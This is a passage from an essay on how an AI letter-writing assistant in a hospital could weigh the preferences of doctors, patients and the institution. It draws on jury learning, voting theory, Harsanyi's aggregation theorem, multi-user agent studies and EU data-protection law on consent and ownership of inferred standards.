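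Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed juries for a hypothetical platform, and the researchers could analyse 16 of the juries. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to affect divisive comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46% of the time about comments whose classification changed, and 37% of the time about the others.

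Whoever picks the jury strongly influences the verdict, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that racist jurors would produce a racist classifier. They also worry that companies will use juries to avoid responsibility for their decisions. They reply that ordinary training also has a jury, which nobody chose deliberately and which was 74% White in their dataset. If a company publishes the composition of its jury, other people can challenge the selection. The program can also calculate the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision, which shows how much the decision depended on who was selected.

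These jurors are only predictions, and their votes involve no discussion. Real cardiologists who disagree about a warning may change their minds when one of them describes a patient who came to harm. The hospital could use the predicted votes to find the letters its doctors are most divided on, and have the doctors discuss those.

### The people affected

The patient is the only person who has to act on the letter, yet made no edits to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the people most directly affected by a system's output should sometimes count for more, partly because they tend to know more about its harms. They might sometimes have a veto. For example, most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could still have the right to refuse.

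It is harder to see how a veto would work for medical letters. A patient usually cannot tell whether a warning about swollen ankles is necessary, and some would rather not read bad news at all. Patients who phone or complain may also differ from the rest.

Patients do have the best claim to decide some questions, such as whether a copy goes to a relative or which language the letter is in. Their reactions are also the best evidence of whether the letter works. The hospital could phone ten patients and ask each what dose they think they should take. If four get it wrong, the letter needs rewriting, however much both doctors like it. This test measures what patients understood, so they don't have to judge the letter.

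### Taste, expertise and fact

None of these people could settle every question in the letter. If the junior doctor's edits decided everything, the letter would lack the warning. If the senior doctor's edits decided everything, every junior doctor would have to write in her style, including habits with no medical purpose. The hospital's standard doesn't cover side effects, and the patient could not have supplied the warning. The wrong dose would have passed under either doctor's judgement or the hospital's standard, and only the patient's medicine box showed the error.

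| Question | Whose judgement should count most | What to do about disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting and sentence style | The doctor who signs the letter | Keep each doctor's preference separately |
| Which side effects to mention | Senior doctors in the field | Show the alternatives and their reasons |
| Whether the words are clear | Patients | Test the letter on more patients |
| Phone number and layout | The hospital | Apply the rule and pass on complaints |
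| The dose | Nobody's; use the prescription | Check with the prescriber |

Voting can help with facts when nothing better is available, and Conitzer and colleagues point to research on this. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But the assistant can look up a prescription, so it should correct the dose and store no preference about it.

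It is not always obvious which category a preference belongs in. Some patients don't understand "hypertension", so using the word is not only a matter of taste. A senior doctor may also defend a habit as clinical judgement. One way to tell is to ask what evidence would change her mind. If a test of patients' understanding would, the hospital can run one. If nothing would, the system should probably record the preference as hers and not apply it to other doctors' letters.

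### Layers, separate stores and visible disagreement

A frozen model can serve all these people if the system controls which of their standards enter the prompt. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the problem as choosing an action $a$ that solves

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_i w_i\,U_i(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in \mathcal{F}$$

where $U_i$ is the value of the action to person $i$, $w_i$ is that person's weight, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of permitted actions. The hospital's rule on phone numbers belongs in $\mathcal{F}$. If it were only a preference with a weight of 5, eight doctors with a weight of 1 each could outvote it.

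Putting everyone's wishes in the prompt and letting the model choose between them is risky. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models, partly on conflicting instructions from people with different levels of authority, and found that even leading models often failed to apply a stable order of priority. They suggest that models may favour whoever writes most assertively or appears most often, because training typically assumes a single user. In the hospital, the model could favour the junior doctor, who edits far more letters than the senior doctor.

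Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, leave the model unchanged and move these decisions to a program around it. Before the model writes anything, the program determines what each user may see and whose instructions take precedence. The model then writes each user's response in a separate call, using only that user's private information, and the program checks every response before sending it. On the benchmark that Yang and colleagues created, this method improved accuracy in following instructions by up to 48.9 percentage points and protected private information against all the benchmark's attacks.

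In both studies, the task included an order of authority. A program can enforce such an order, but the hospital has to supply it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants whose work affects third parties, lists conflicts among people with authority over the same assistant as a subject for future work.

The hospital's assistant could keep separate stores of preferences for the hospital, each medical specialty, each doctor and each patient. Each preference would be labelled with its topic, such as length, vocabulary or warnings, and the kind of letter it covers. When two preferences conflict, the assistant would follow the one from the store with authority over that topic. The junior doctor's rule "use technical terms" would then stop applying to letters to patients but still apply to his letters to colleagues. If he moved to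 another department, he would take his own store with him but not the specialty's.

People within one layer can also disagree, and the assistant should then show the disagreement. Conitzer and colleagues suggest listing several typical answers in the response. A patient needs one clear instruction, so the list should go to the doctor before he signs. A note such as "two of the three cardiologists add a warning about swollen ankles" would let him choose, and the system would record the choice as his.

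Conitzer and colleagues also propose simulating a vote each time the system is used, without fine-tuning the LLM. The assistant would write ten drafts, predict how each of five cardiologists would rate them, and apply a voting rule to the 50 predicted ratings. The vote would depend on the accuracy of those predictions, and prompted models still predict individual raters poorly.

The hospital could avoid some conflicts by giving each department its own assistant. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners who split up and go to different restaurants. But a patient who attended two departments might then get contradictory letters.

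### Where averaging fails

Suppose a copy of each letter also goes to the patient's family doctor. The patient wants a letter of 120 words, the junior doctor 150, the senior doctor 420, and the family doctor 450, with all the test results. Each would accept any length within 60 words of their ideal. The average is 285 words, which none of them would accept. A letter of 135 words would suit two of them, and so would one of 435. Two letters, a short one for the patient and a long one for the family doctor, would suit everybody.

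There is a respectable argument for a kind of averaging. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that each person's preferences, and the system's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

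But this is a sum of how much each person values an outcome, not an average of what they ask for. If an acceptable letter is worth 1 to each of the four people and any other letter is worth 0, the sum is 0 for a letter of 285 words and 2 for one of 135 or 435. The theorem therefore doesn't support averaging the lengths. It also needs a common scale for different people's utilities, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that there is one. Here, such a scale would have to set how many clumsy sentences for a doctor are as bad as one confused patient.

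Rankings avoid the need for a common scale, but the result can depend on the voting rule. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options, which could be three templates for the letter:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated because only six people rank it first, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the templates two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which forms a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, and B comes first.

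Near-duplicate drafts can also change which draft wins, and an LLM that writes several drafts will often produce them. Suppose 52% of the doctors prefer a short draft and 48% a long one. If the assistant offers two almost identical short drafts, each may get 26% of first choices, and the long draft wins. The Borda count, which standard training on human preferences implicitly applies, is very sensitive to near-duplicates.

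People may also exaggerate their ratings once they know how the system combines them. Suppose a doctor thinks a draft deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two colleagues to give it 6. Rating it 0 instead of 3 would lower the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to the score she wants. If the system used the median, she would gain nothing by exaggerating, because the median would be 6 either way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys proofs that some methods of learning from human feedback lack desirable properties of aggregation, and describes alignment as a search for fair principles for dealing with people's different values. The hospital could start by publishing its voting rule before anyone rates a draft.

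### Consent and ownership

After a year, the hospital has a detailed description of how its senior doctor works, including the warnings she adds, how she words bad news, and perhaps how many mistakes she misses after ten hours on duty. The hospital paid for her work and wants its letters to stay good after she leaves, but she developed her judgement over a whole career. The description could help another hospital do without her, or be used at a disciplinary hearing.

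Kirk and colleagues write that personalisation could give people a sense of ownership over the technology, but that their feedback could also amount to "extractive volunteer labour". Gordon and colleagues raise a privacy risk, because a model of individual annotators can contain private views and attributes that an attacker might recover. They recommend warning annotators about this when collecting new data. Removing names would not always help. If the hospital has only one cardiologist, people could still tell that "the cardiology standard" is hers.

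If a system infers a description of a senior doctor's standards from her edits to a junior doctor's letter, a European court case suggests that she would have some rights over that description. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a trainee accountant wanted to see his marked examination script. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, and observed that the comments were also information relating to the examiner. By the same reasoning, the senior doctor's edits relate to both doctors, and the description inferred from them relates to her. In the European Union she could then probably ask to see it and have errors corrected. She would not own it, however, and the case does not settle what her employer may do with it.

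The hospital has its strongest claim to the standards it has openly adopted. Once the cardiologists have agreed that letters about amlodipine should mention swollen ankles, that is hospital policy, and a doctor who leaves cannot take it away. The hospital has much less claim to her personal phrasing, and could give her a copy of it and delete its own.

Using the description to assess her performance would need a separate agreement, and might be unwise even with one. If she knows that managers count her corrections, she may start editing to look thorough, and the assistant will learn from those edits.

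She should be able to refuse a sale to another hospital or a software company, or to ask for payment, but her consent would not be enough for the sale of raw examples, which contain patients' details. Consent also means little if refusing could damage a career, so a junior doctor should be able to use the assistant with learning switched off. Such terms are easier to honour with written stores than with trained weights, provided the system has recorded whose edits each description came from.
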